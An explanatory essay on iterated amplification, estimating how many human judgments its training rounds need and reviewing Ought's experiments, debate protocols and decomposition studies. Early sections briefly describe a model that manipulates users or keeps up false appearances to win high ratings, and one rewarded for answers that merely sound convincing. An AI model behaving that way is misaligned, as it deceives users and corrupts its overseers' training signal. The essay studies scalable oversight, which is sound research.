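# How many human judgments iterated amplification needs, and how to reduce them

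## Iterated amplification and its need for human judgment

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training an AI system to do work that people can neither do nor check on their own. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei set out the method at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person works on a hard question with several copies of the current model. Developers then train the model to quickly produce the answers that this team reaches slowly, and the improved model joins the person for the next round.

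Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that lack a training signal, which is whatever tells a learning system how well it is doing. A program can supply the signal in Go, because the rules determine who won. For many everyday tasks, a person supplies it by demonstrating the task or judging the model's attempt. Neither source works for setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, because one person cannot take in everything that matters and the results take years to appear. Developers then tend to train the model on something measurable that correlates with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, and warn that a model that pursues it hard enough may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

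*Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's lay account of the method, names two assumptions. The first is that a person can identify the smaller parts that make up a given piece of the large task. The second is that a person can do the smallest parts unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

Researchers now count iterated amplification as a form of amplified (or scalable) oversight, the use of AI to extend what a human can judge. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) include it in their survey of such methods in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. But they plan to put most of their own effort at Google DeepMind into debate, a related method in which two copies of a model show a human judge flaws in each other's answers.

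### One round

The 2018 paper writes H for the human, X for the model in training, and $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for H working with several copies of X. One round goes like this:

1. H reads a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁ whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers it. H reads the subanswer and writes the next subquestion, until H has k subanswers.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A to the original question.
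4. After H has done this for many questions, developers train X to produce A when it sees only Q.

Amplification is every step up to the answer A. Distillation is training X on the results, and the two together make a round. The overseer is whoever supplies the training signal, here H together with the copies of X. In the 2018 implementation, data collection and training ran continuously and in parallel, so a round is more a unit for counting than a distinct event.

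At the start X answers at random, so its subanswers are useless. H can still answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones, X learns the harder answers, and the process repeats. The team never has to be much better than X alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that X can learn even if ten copies working together do just 10% better than one, and even if the copies have to work one after another.

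The paper gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Training a model to imitate people's verdicts will pass on their mistakes, which may be large, while training it on how transit systems actually perform means waiting ten years for each new data point. Under amplification, H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of X answer these questions. H then has to decide, say, whether better service for one group of riders justifies a higher price and a greater risk of breakdowns, and gives a verdict that X is trained on.

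Each of these subquestions divides again. Total cost splits into construction, maintenance, non-financial costs such as disruption during the building work, and how to weigh money now against money later. Construction cost splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. Within a round, H splits the question only once, rather than working through the whole outline. The copy of X that receives "compare the total costs" answers immediately, drawing on earlier training in which a human split questions of that kind. The trained model learns to match the verdicts, and may reach them without following the outline.

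The ideal limit of iterated amplification is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), defines it in *Humans Consulting HCH* as a person who can consult a perfect imitation of themselves, who can consult another, and so on without end. This is in effect a huge tree of humans asking one another questions. A reader asked what a tree of ten levels could do if everyone in it had one day and ten questions. Christiano guessed that a slightly stronger version could get from no calculus to roughly general relativity. The reader doubted this, since a day is too short to become fluent in calculus. With real people, the ten-level tree would take about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. Amplification puts copies of a model in every place but one, so H works on only one node at a time.

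### Why a human has to take part

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, uses a very similar procedure with no human in it. Its network suggests moves, and a slow search calls on the network many times to find better moves than the network alone would pick. The network then trains to predict what the search will choose. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing Christiano's scheme, uses this as its central analogy, with the search as the amplification step and the training as the distillation step.

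The analogy fails because Go has an external objective and the transit designs do not, and this difference is why human time is needed. In Go, the search can be an ordinary algorithm because the rules determine which positions win. For the transit designs, what makes one answer better than another is implicit in how H chooses subquestions and weighs the subanswers, which usually takes value judgments as well as facts. X is supposed to learn the goal from those choices while it is also becoming competent. Christiano and colleagues point out that if there were an outside measure of quality, developers could drop the human and let a program search for whatever way of predicting the answer worked best.

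A bad split can therefore lose the goal altogether. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which handing out subtasks helped with factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks revealed what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, which was the original question. More careful answers to the same subquestions would hardly have helped. Which tasks people can usefully split, and how to preserve the goal when they do, are still open problems.

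Without an external objective, the goal must come from a human somewhere in the process, but this does not imply that a human must make every decision. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sufficiently sophisticated X could take over even finding useful subquestions. All the proposals for saving human time keep the human as the source of the goal and reduce the number of decisions humans make.

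### Imitation and reward

Developers can distill in two ways. With imitation, X trains to predict the amplified overseer's answer to a question, as in the 2018 experiments. With reward, X writes its own answer, the amplified overseer judges it, and X trains by reinforcement learning, trying out answers and shifting toward those that score well. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use reward.

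Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compares the two under the names imitative and approval-based amplification. Judging an answer is generally easier than producing one, so approval may give a richer signal and more efficient training, though imitation might also provide a fairly rich signal if a powerful language model measures how far X's answer is from the overseer's. With approval, a model free to answer in its own way may also come up with ideas no human would have had. But X then gains from anything that makes H approve, including an answer that merely sounds convincing. The ideal limit of imitation is HCH, a tree made up only of humans, while the limit of approval is a tree in which humans alternate with models that each maximize some human's approval. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that the second tree has the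 right goals.

Training by reward is already standard practice in a simpler setting, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its initial training on text, a language model often doesn't behave quite as its developers want, and no algorithm can check its behavior for them. People could write model answers, but as Shah and colleagues explain, it is quicker and cheaper to have them rate the model's own outputs, and comparing several outputs gives information that a single demonstration doesn't. Each recorded judgment, usually a choice between two outputs, is a label. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these labels. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can grade far more outputs than people could read. In the terms used here, RLHF is distillation by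 reward with an overseer who has no copies of X to help, so it is the obvious baseline for judging how much human judgment amplification needs.

### Why human time became the worry

In image classification, people label a set of pictures once, and any number of models can train on those labels. Christiano's essay *Efficient feedback*, which is also on the explanatory website Arbital, describes two situations in which feedback can't be reused this way. In the first, people judge a model's own outputs and the range of possible outputs is large, so the feedback is about answers that another model might never give. In the second, a model acts in a complex environment, and different models face different situations because they affect their surroundings differently.

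Christiano's running example is a system that answers questions in ordinary language. Its developers could collect a database of questions with human answers and reuse it for every new system. But training on the database gives credit only to the human answer, however good other answers are. It also pushes the system to answer as a person would, so the system won't learn to use stiff, formulaic wording when that is the clearest it can manage, to admit ignorance of a common-sense fact instead of guessing, or to do better than the human reviewers on subjects it finds easy. Real conversations also include exchanges that the database doesn't cover, because users ask for clarification or explain at length the particular mistakes that the system keeps making.

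Scoring the system's own answers deals with these faults, but people have to keep doing it. A new system gives different answers, so the old scores are little help in evaluating it. Training also changes a single system's answers, and people have to score the new ones for training to continue. Christiano sees one way to reduce this work, which is to have a model learn to compare answers. Absolute scores need constant readjustment as a system improves, while a model that has learned to compare answers can go on comparing better ones. The essay doesn't estimate how fast feedback goes stale, so the argument establishes that people must keep supplying new judgments but not how many.

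Christiano thought the expense of human involvement was an especially hard constraint on getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want, which he then called "AI control" and people now call alignment. In his view, more human involvement tends to be better for alignment, and several approaches use a great deal of it.

Iterated amplification is one of the methods that need many human judgments, and X changes by design as the rounds go on. The argument applies directly to distillation by reward, since H judges what the current X produces. It also applies to much of distillation by imitation. A good human answer to Q stays good whichever model trains on it, but most of H's decisions in a round respond to subanswers from X, which change as X improves. Only the first subquestion depends on Q alone. Christiano and colleagues therefore had to keep their record of H's decisions up to date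 throughout training, even though they distilled by imitation.

A single judgment can also take a long time. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016) reports Christiano's remark that a good evaluation might take several hours for a decision that a machine made in one second. At three hours, the evaluation takes about 10,000 times as long as the decision. Copies of X can do much of the groundwork, which is the point of amplification, but H still has to read and judge what they produce.

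The Arbital essay suggests reducing the need for human feedback by training a model to predict the human's ratings, sending people only the cases likely to teach the most, and combining scarce feedback with plentiful data of other kinds. It presents these as research directions and does not estimate how much any of them would help. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* says the finished model should take about as many resources to run as one trained in the usual way, but leaves open how many resources training would take. The first experiments could not answer that question because they used a hand-written program in place of H. OpenAI explained that using a real person would have introduced complications, and the team planned to try it later.

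## What counts as a query, and how many a round needs

Researchers measure human oversight in at least five units: decisions, whole transcripts, comparisons, bits and minutes. The same small piece of work can count as 1 in one unit and 23 in another, so any total depends on the unit.

### The possible units

Suppose H is comparing the two transit designs and asks four subquestions, about usefulness, cost, risks and public support. Christiano and colleagues store the whole exchange as one transcript,

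$$\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A),$$

which holds k + 1 human decisions: the k subquestions and the final answer. With k = 4, that is five. Someone who counts transcripts will report a fifth as many as someone who counts decisions, for the same work. It is an easy slip to make. Christiano and colleagues themselves describe what they collected from H as "queries" in one place and "examples" in another.

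A comparison, the usual label in RLHF, provides at most one bit of information (which of two outputs is better), however much the person had to read first. A written subquestion provides much more.

Theorists of debate count in bits, but they differ on which bits to count. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) models the human as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns 0 or 1, and counts each call to it as one query. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. In one of its protocols, a debater writes down the value of every gate in a logic circuit, and the opponent points to a gate whose value is wrong. With a million gates, the judge reads about 20 bits to identify that gate and three more, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, to check it.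 A person would experience reading these roughly 23 bits as one small judgment.

Neither way of counting bits includes the effort of understanding the question. A call to the oracle counts the same whether the question is about one logic gate or about the statistics in a research paper. Minutes of work include this effort, and developers pay for that time. But minutes vary with the person, the task and the software, and an experiment that uses a program in place of H has no human working time to measure.

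From here on, a query is one decision that H supplies in a transcript: a subquestion, a final answer or a comparison. Multiplying the number of queries by the estimated time per query gives the hours of human work.

### A full tree, or one level at a time

Without any trained model, people would have to fill the whole tree of questions themselves. Call each person's place in it a workspace, with one question to answer and the option of asking subquestions. If every question leads to four subquestions, and the tree has ten levels below the root, the number of workspaces is

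$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^{10} = \frac{4^{11} - 1}{3} = 1{,}398{,}101.$$

Three quarters of the workspaces are in the bottom row. Each workspace takes one decision to produce its answer, and each except the root takes another to ask the subquestion that created it, so the tree takes 2,796,201 decisions. At a minute each, that is about 46,600 hours, or 23 years of full-time work, to answer one question. Li and colleagues give the work of exploring a full tree with q subclaims per claim and depth d as $q^d$, which is the size of the bottom row.

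Each further level multiplies the human work by about four, so partial automation doesn't help much. A program that took over nine decisions in ten would cut the work tenfold, but two more levels would multiply it by about sixteen.

With distillation, X stands in for everything below the first split, so H fills only one workspace per question. If H works on N questions in each round, with k subquestions per question, then R rounds take

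$$R \times N \times (k + 1)$$

decisions. With N = 10,000, k = 4 and R = 10, this comes to 500,000 decisions, or about 8,300 hours at a minute each. That is a little over four years of full-time work, less than a fifth of what the single full tree needs, and the result is a model that can answer other questions too. Extra depth is also much cheaper. Another level costs another round, which adds 50,000 decisions instead of multiplying the total by four. (Strictly, ten rounds correspond to only nine levels below the root, because H works alone in the first. Matching the ten-level tree takes an eleventh round, for a total of 550,000.)

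Some of the three inputs are better grounded than others. Four subquestions is reasonable, since answering a question in the 2018 experiments took between 3 and 10 calls to the model that stood in for H. The figure of ten rounds depends on every distillation working well enough for the next round to build on it.

N = 10,000 is the least certain figure. H has to answer enough questions for a model to generalize from them, and Christiano and colleagues point out that these must cover every subquestion asked along the way as well as the questions developers care about. Researchers at Ought, a nonprofit that studied how people can divide up thinking, began to estimate how much data this takes. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that they trained models on small sets of human decompositions and found a power law, in which halving the model's error multiplies the data needed by a constant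 that depends on the task. Halving the error takes four times as much data if the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, and 1,024 times as much if it is inversely proportional to the tenth root. On questions such as how much all the world's beards weigh, Ought's model, a version of GPT-2, matched the human's next step only 15% of the time. Later language models are far more capable, which should reduce N, but these experiments don't establish its value for a realistic task.

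### What each saving does to the count

One proposed way to reduce the number of human judgments is to train a predictor, H', to make H's decisions. H then answers only enough questions to train H', and H' answers the rest of the N questions. The formula still includes the number of rounds, because H' has to adapt as X's subanswers change. Sparse evaluation also reduces N, because in distillation by reward X can attempt many questions while H judges only a few of the attempts.

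Ought proposed memoization, which reuses H's earlier decision when the same situation comes up again, so H can skip individual decisions within a transcript. This should work best for the first subquestion, because exact repeats become rarer as the transcript accumulates subanswers from X.

R might fall too. X started from random answers in 2018, but a developer today would start from a language model that can already answer most easy questions, and could probably skip the early rounds. H could also reduce k by writing all four subquestions at once, which turns five requests into two by one way of counting. This might not save time, because H would do about as much writing as before, and H could no longer base the second subquestion on the answer to the first.

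It is tempting to multiply the savings together. Suppose H' can handle a share p of the decisions, reuse can handle a share m, and the two overlap on a share o. The share left for H is

$$1 - p - m + o.$$

Multiplying the savings assumes that o = pm, meaning that repeated situations are no easier to predict than new ones. With p = 0.8 and m = 0.5, this leaves H with 10% of the decisions, or 50,000 of the 500,000. But recurring situations are among the easiest for a model trained on past decisions to predict. If all the repeats fall within the predictable 80%, then o = 0.5 and H is left with 100,000 decisions, the same number as with the predictor alone.

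The hours shrink even less, because the remaining decisions are the hard ones. If the predictable 80% take half a minute each and the other 20% take three minutes, the average is still one minute. Handing the predictable ones to H' then removes 400,000 decisions but only 3,300 hours. The remaining 100,000 decisions take 5,000 hours, which is 60% of the original time.

Sparse evaluation interacts with the other two savings in another way. If H judges a random tenth of the questions, the sample has the same mix of easy and hard cases as the whole, so at first this saving multiplies with the others. But H' has a tenth as many decisions to learn from, and there are fewer old situations to reuse, so p and m both fall. If developers instead pick the tenth that looks hardest, they have already excluded most of the predictable and repeated cases, which leaves less for the other two methods to save.

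### What trees of people have cost in practice

In late 2018, Ought tried to run such trees with real people in seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants, for a total of about 50 hours of participant time. In most sessions, the participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one workspace at a time and usually had 90 seconds for it. Ought found that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes take at least one to two hours when a group splits them up this way, roughly twelve times as long. At 90 seconds each, that is at least 40 to 80 workspaces. A full tree with four subquestions per question has 85 workspaces with three levels below the root.

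The groups finished only a few of the questions they tried, though Ought thought they could have solved many more with extra time. Ought concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic and the problems needlessly hard. It came to prefer limiting how much text a workspace could take in and send out, for instance to 400 characters. To save labor, Ought let some users see all the background information and answer the less interesting subquestions directly, which replaced a whole branch of the tree with one answer.

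A related experiment had people work in sequence instead of in a tree. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, recruited 103 volunteer programmers, each of whom spent ten minutes on a math and programming problem and then passed notes and code to a stranger. One player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain took 41 turns, nearly seven hours of work, and failed, probably because of a one-line bug that was hard to find in ten minutes. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, so they say only that relay is probably less efficient with inexperienced players.

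In a forum post, Richard Möhn roughly estimated that running trees routinely would take 600 to 36,000 users. The estimate was for a site modeled on Stack Overflow that could answer one root question within three hours at any time of the week. Möhn assumed 15 to 300 workspaces per tree, one to five actions per workspace, and that 10% to 70% of users would be active. Möhn also assumed that one person could work on only 10% to 70% of a tree's workspaces before clues from one gave away the context of another. Möhn called these inputs sloppy and probably overconfident.

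The work itself accounts for very little of that number. The largest tree in the estimate has 300 workspaces with five actions each, or 1,500 actions, which would take 25 hours at a minute per action. Nine people working without a break could finish in three hours if no step had to wait for another. Möhn's site needs hundreds or thousands of users because most of them are absent at any given moment and those who are present may already know too much. The estimate therefore reflects the need to keep people on call rather than the amount of labor in a tree. A training run could use far fewer people because it doesn't need an answer within three hours. The estimate also covers only small trees, since 300 workspaces is fewer than a full tree has at four levels below the root.

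Andreas Stuhlmüller, who headed Ought, replied that larger experiments would eventually be necessary. He planned to begin with longer sessions and paid contractors instead of volunteers. By October 2019 Ought had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week. At that rate, they would need a little over a year to make the 500,000 decisions in the worked example, and about six years to complete the single ten-level tree.

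By then Ought had changed the task. Having people produce answers by splitting up questions had required "extremely large trees of work" for anything interesting, so participants now judged answers that experts had already written. One expert was honest and the other was trying to mislead. The judge could not read the whole text and had to question both. The trees still grew too large. Ought describes an extreme case that had used 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, spread over 22 people, and still had no answer after more than two months. To fix this, Ought had the two experts agree on a single path down the tree and concede everything else. A path through ten levels has 11 workspaces, compared with 1.4 million in the full tree. However, the result depends on the honest expert choosing the right path.

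The formula leaves out one more multiplier, the number of people who judge each decision. People disagree, so one opinion may not be enough. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had experts make claims about movie reviews and support them with subclaims and quotations. Other people then judged each step without seeing the rest of the argument. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 such arguments. The most detailed versions averaged about four steps each and received 7.5 judgments per step, or 32 judgments to check one claim about a one-page review. Even so, the judges disagreed so much that accuracy ranged from 55% to 67% depending on which of three rules Ought used to combine their judgments.

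Collecting seven opinions per decision would raise the worked example's total to 3.5 million judgments and 58,000 hours. Training probably needs fewer, because a model that learns from many single judgments can average out much of the noise, and developers may do better to spend the extra judgments on new questions. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most judges share, and Ought's judges tended to believe claims in general, including false ones.

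### Harder tasks take longer to judge

The worked example allows a minute per decision. Ought allowed 90 seconds for a whole workspace, or 18 seconds per decision for a workspace with four subquestions and an answer. A minute is generous by that standard, but much less so compared with the time experts need to judge professional work.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations that take a professional seven hours on average. Experts in each occupation compared the models' work with a human's, without being told which was which. On the 220 published tasks, each comparison took over an hour. Three experts graded each of three attempts per task, so each model needed 1,980 comparisons. If the experts did them one at a time, they would take a full year of expert work.

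Marking exams is slow even with an official marking scheme. According to *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), one physics olympiad exam with about 350 scripts typically occupies about 20 graders for two and a half days, often for more than 12 hours a day. That suggests nearly two hours per script, though this estimate comes from staffing figures rather than logged grading times. Grading research takes even longer. In *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published AI research, expert grading took tens of hours per paper, and the developers built an AI judge because human grading was impractical.

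The table applies these times to the 500,000 decisions of the worked example.

| Time per decision | Comparable case | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds | A fifth of a 90-second workspace at Ought | 2,500 |
| 1 minute | The worked example | 8,300 |
| 10 minutes | One turn in the relay run by Goldhaber and Evans | 83,000 |
| 1 hour | One expert comparison by Patwardhan and colleagues | 500,000 |
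| 20 hours | Grading for one paper in *PaperBench* | 10 million |

In the last two cases the experts judged whole pieces of work without help, which amplification is supposed to avoid. If H can always split a question into parts that are quick to judge, a harder task needs more rounds, but each decision stays about as short. Each extra round would then add about 830 hours to the 8,300. If some parts can't be split this way, H has to spend longer reading and thinking about them, and the total rises toward the larger figures lower in the table.

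Ought's movie-review arguments suggest that it is hard to keep decisions short. Under one rule for combining the judgments, the judges accepted nine false claims, and Ought partly blamed eight of these errors on steps that were still too complex. It suggested simpler steps, among other remedies, but simpler steps require larger trees. With distillation, larger trees mean a higher k or more rounds, so making more decisions uses up some of the time saved on each one.

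## Query counts in the 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues seem to be the only team to have published a count of calls to H over a complete run of amplification. In their 2018 experiments, they called H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. Ordinary supervised learning, which trains a model on questions paired with correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples to learn the same tasks. But H was a program, and the tasks were puzzles that a conventional algorithm can solve.

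### The training loop

Four processes ran in parallel throughout training:

1. H answered randomly chosen questions with help from X, and the software saved each exchange as a transcript.
2. H' trained on these transcripts to predict H's decisions.
3. H' took H's place and answered many more questions with help from X.
4. X trained on the questions and final answers from process 3.

H therefore taught X only indirectly. H' learned how to split questions and combine subanswers, and Christiano and colleagues expected this to take much less data than learning to answer the questions directly. H' received only the questions and answers so far, not the whole puzzle, and it could copy symbols from earlier in the exchange.

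### The five tasks

Each puzzle was a random set of facts, such as a network of points and arrows, and X had to answer many questions about it. "Expression evaluation" below means working out the value of a variable from a list of definitions that refer to one another.

| Task | Question for X | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repeats of the same shuffle? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
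| Expression evaluation | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition, then evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another? | Find the first point on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
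| Wildcard search | What do the values of all binary strings that fit a pattern add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

Suppose the question is where item x ends up after 13 shuffles. H asks where x is after six shuffles, and X answers y. H asks where y is after six more, and X answers z. H then asks where a single shuffle takes z, and gives the reply as the final answer. The paper calls this last subquestion a primitive question. The software looks up the correct answer without using X. Facts about the puzzle enter the process through primitive questions.

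Training started with puzzles of size 8 and worked up to size 64. The size increased whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. H could reply with a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent, and these replies didn't count toward the 85% because they are easy to predict. About half the puzzles were of the current size, and the rest were usually smaller. Supervised learning needed this curriculum too, so it wasn't specific to amplification.

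X learned all five tasks without being given correct answers to the full questions, and was at worst modestly slower than supervised learning. On the shuffling task, X was always a little less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team was a little less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because the team needed several correct subanswers to get one answer right.

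### What the counts include

X needed only modestly more training steps with amplification than with supervised learning, and it trained on a similar number of questions either way. Under amplification, H' produced nearly all the answers. The number of examples differs by about a thousand to one because the small figures for amplification count only the calls to H.

H' probably handled tens of millions of questions in each run. A run used 100,000 to 200,000 batches of 50 puzzles, with 64 or 128 questions per puzzle by the end. If the puzzles had been that large from the start, X would have trained on 320 million to 1.28 billion questions, counting repeats. X trained on each question about ten times, so this would be 32 to 128 million different questions. The true number is lower because the early puzzles were small.

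Producing the training answers roughly doubled the computation per question. For each answer, the software called X and H' between 3 and 10 times each, which took about as much computation as training X on the answer ten times. Christiano and colleagues produced the answers in parallel on a separate machine, so the training took no longer.

The paper's wording does not make clear whether one call to H is a single decision or a whole transcript. Its comparison with supervised learning makes more sense if a call is a transcript, since each supervised learning example is a whole question with its answer.

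If each subquestion and the final answer count as separate decisions, the number of decisions is several times higher. The shuffling task takes two subquestions for an even number of shuffles and three for an odd number, plus the final answer, so its 7,000 calls would be 21,000 to 28,000 decisions. At a minute each, these would take about 350 to 470 hours instead of 117. With 3 to 10 decisions per transcript, the total for all five tasks would rise from 67,000 to between 201,000 and 670,000. The task with the most decisions would need at most 240,000, still far below tens of millions.

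The table has a bigger omission, which is the answers that software supplied to primitive questions. In expression evaluation, answering each question begins with a primitive question about the variable's definition, and usually ends with another about the result of combining two values. H' asked these too, so the software must have supplied tens of millions of correct answers over a whole run.

Whether that matters for human time depends on what the primitive questions are. A program can look up a figure in a budget, but spotting a suspicious line in a log file, OpenAI's example of a small task, takes judgment. If people had to make every such judgment, amplification could need as many human answers as supervised learning. In OpenAI's description of the method, people avoid this by demonstrating small tasks only until the model can do them, but those demonstrations should be counted too.

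The figures for both methods also show how much data the runs used, not the minimum they needed. Christiano and colleagues tried to keep calls to H to a minimum, but they had less reason to limit supervised examples, because a program could generate as many as they wanted. Someone paying people to write those examples might have accepted lower accuracy or reused each example more often. The real saving could therefore be smaller than a thousandfold, though it is probably still large.

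### Whether decompositions are cheap to learn

H' could learn from so few examples partly because the rules were simple. In the shuffling task, the software wrote the number of shuffles in binary, so H' could do almost the whole job by copying symbols. H halves the number by dropping its last digit, which turns 1101 (thirteen) into 110 (six), and a last digit of 1 means that one more shuffle is needed.

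The same rule works at every level. Problems with two or three shuffles are at the first level and need no help from X. Each doubling adds a level, so problems with 32 to 63 shuffles are at the fifth. Once H' can split 13 shuffles, it has little left to learn about splitting 52. H' also has little to relearn as X improves, because H passes X's answers along without judging them. H can't do that when comparing transit designs, because a better cost estimate may change what H wants to ask next.

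Christiano and colleagues warn that realistic tasks will need much more data, and that a model of H might have to be a high-quality language model. They also say that their experiments shed no light on whether people can split up interesting real tasks. But they expect decompositions to remain much cheaper to learn than the tasks themselves, because splitting a question with X's help is "strictly easier" than solving it without X. Spelled out, the argument is:

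1. Anyone who can solve a task alone can also do H's job, by ignoring X and giving the answer.
2. H's job is therefore no harder than solving the task alone.
3. A job that is easier to do takes fewer examples to learn.

The first two steps hold, but they show only that H's job is no harder. If a task has no useful split, H's job is the whole task and nothing is saved. The third step is often true but not always. Deciding whether better service justifies a higher fare may take H a few seconds once H has the facts. But the decision depends on how H weighs riders against taxpayers and convenience against risk, and H' may need many examples to learn that. H' must also predict what this particular H would do, and people can split the same question in many ways.

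The argument is weakest when the hard part of a problem is finding the right way to split it. For example, a mathematical proof may depend on a lemma, an intermediate result from which the rest follows easily. Someone who can split the problem into "prove the lemma" and "finish the proof from there" has already had the main idea.

Shortest path is a small version of this problem, since H needs a point on the best route but doesn't know the route. Christiano and colleagues solved this by having H ask X for the point too. H gets two suggestions, though the second may be a random neighbor of the starting point. It checks that both are neighbors of the starting point and keeps the one that X estimates to be closer to the destination. H only has to compare suggestions, so its job stays simple.

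This works because a random guess is often right. The network has twice as many arrows as points, so a typical point has only about two neighbors to choose from. Guessing at random would almost never produce a useful lemma. Even with this help, shortest path and union find took two to four times as many calls to H as the other tasks. The difficulty of choosing a point may not be the only reason, since their decompositions are also more complicated in other ways.

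In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) directly compared how language models learn to split questions and to answer them. They had GPT-3.5 split questions into at most three subquestions and then answer those. They trained a much smaller model, Vicuna-13B, to imitate either the splitting or the answering, and tested it on school math problems (GSM8K), questions about a passage of text (DROP) and questions that combine two facts (Bamboogle).

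| Model that splits | Model that answers | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna, trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, untrained | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to answer | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

"Untrained" here means without this extra training. After training, Vicuna was about as good as GPT-3.5 at splitting questions. Training it to answer them helped a lot on the math problems, though it still did far worse than GPT-3.5, and made its results slightly or much worse on the other two sets.

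These results support the idea that splitting is the easier skill to pass on. They don't show how few examples it takes, because they didn't vary the amount of training data, which came from sets of 7,500 questions for GSM8K and 77,400 for DROP. The questions were also easy to split. Using an untrained Vicuna to split the math problems lowered the score by only about two points.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the ability to split questions well is "easy to distill but difficult to acquire". They compare it to a physics theorem, which is much easier to learn in class than to discover from observations. That would suit amplification, where H makes the discovery and H' only has to learn it. But this reduces the number of human judgments only if one discovery applies to many questions. If every new problem needs its own idea, H' can't learn that idea from H's earlier transcripts, and the developers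 have to query H again.

Splitting can also be easy because someone has already solved the problem. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), researchers trained an open model, Code-LLaMA, to break up solutions to programming problems so that people and AI systems could check them more easily. The model learned from examples made with GPT-4, and the solutions it split helped the checkers more than those GPT-4 split in its ordinary way. But it received a complete solution with each problem, so it didn't have to find a split that would lead to one.

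A decomposition that is easy for H' to learn may still be useless for training X. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) gives the example of multiplying large numbers. H' could learn the rule from a handful of examples, because it is simple: 384 × 19 is 300 × 19 plus 84 × 19, and so on down to single digits. But X would still fail, because a small neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even from correct answers.

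Evans and colleagues also doubt that people's usual ways of solving problems would give the most useful decompositions. Before the first query, researchers would have to find out which decompositions help most and then train experts to write them. The 2018 counts don't include this human time because Christiano and colleagues wrote the decompositions themselves. They also trained a separate model for each task, so each model only had to learn to split one family of questions. A general assistant would have to learn to split many. If each family took as many calls as the 2018 tasks did, the total would grow with the number of families, unless what H' learned from one carried over to the next.

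### Later attempts

In July 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no implementation other than the 2018 one. Other researchers later ran the original code on small versions of the shuffling task, again with a program as H. Nobody seems to have published a run of the full loop with people as H.

OpenAI came closest with a project on summarizing novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cut each book into short passages. A version of GPT-3 summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarized the whole book. People wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two model outputs. They could judge a higher-level summary using the model's summaries of the parts, without reading the book. The team estimated that collecting data without this help would cost over 50 times as much per data point.

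That is a saving in human time, measured with real people. But a fixed program split the book, so neither the people nor the model had to choose subquestions. The project therefore gives no evidence about how many examples it takes to learn to choose good ones. The finished model also still worked through the book piece by piece, whereas in full amplification X would learn to produce the final summary directly.

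The team found that judgments about one part of the work carried over to the rest. To avoid wasting human time on poor inputs, they first trained the model only on passages from the beginning of each book. They then added the first summary of summaries, which usually combined 10 to 13 passages. By that point, the model could already handle the rest of the book, including levels it hadn't trained on, probably because every step was a summary and used the same skill, as in the shuffling task. Still, the summaries often left out important details, and only about 5% matched the quality of those written by people.

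In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), programmers wrote a procedure for splitting up questions about scientific papers, looked at where it went wrong, and improved it over many versions. One human correction could affect every later question, whereas a query in the 2018 experiments settled only one step of one question. The procedure that worked best for one type of question also worked best on a second dataset, where it got 69% of a sample right. But the researchers thought almost all decompositions so far, including to some extent their own, were fairly simple, and they left distillation for later.

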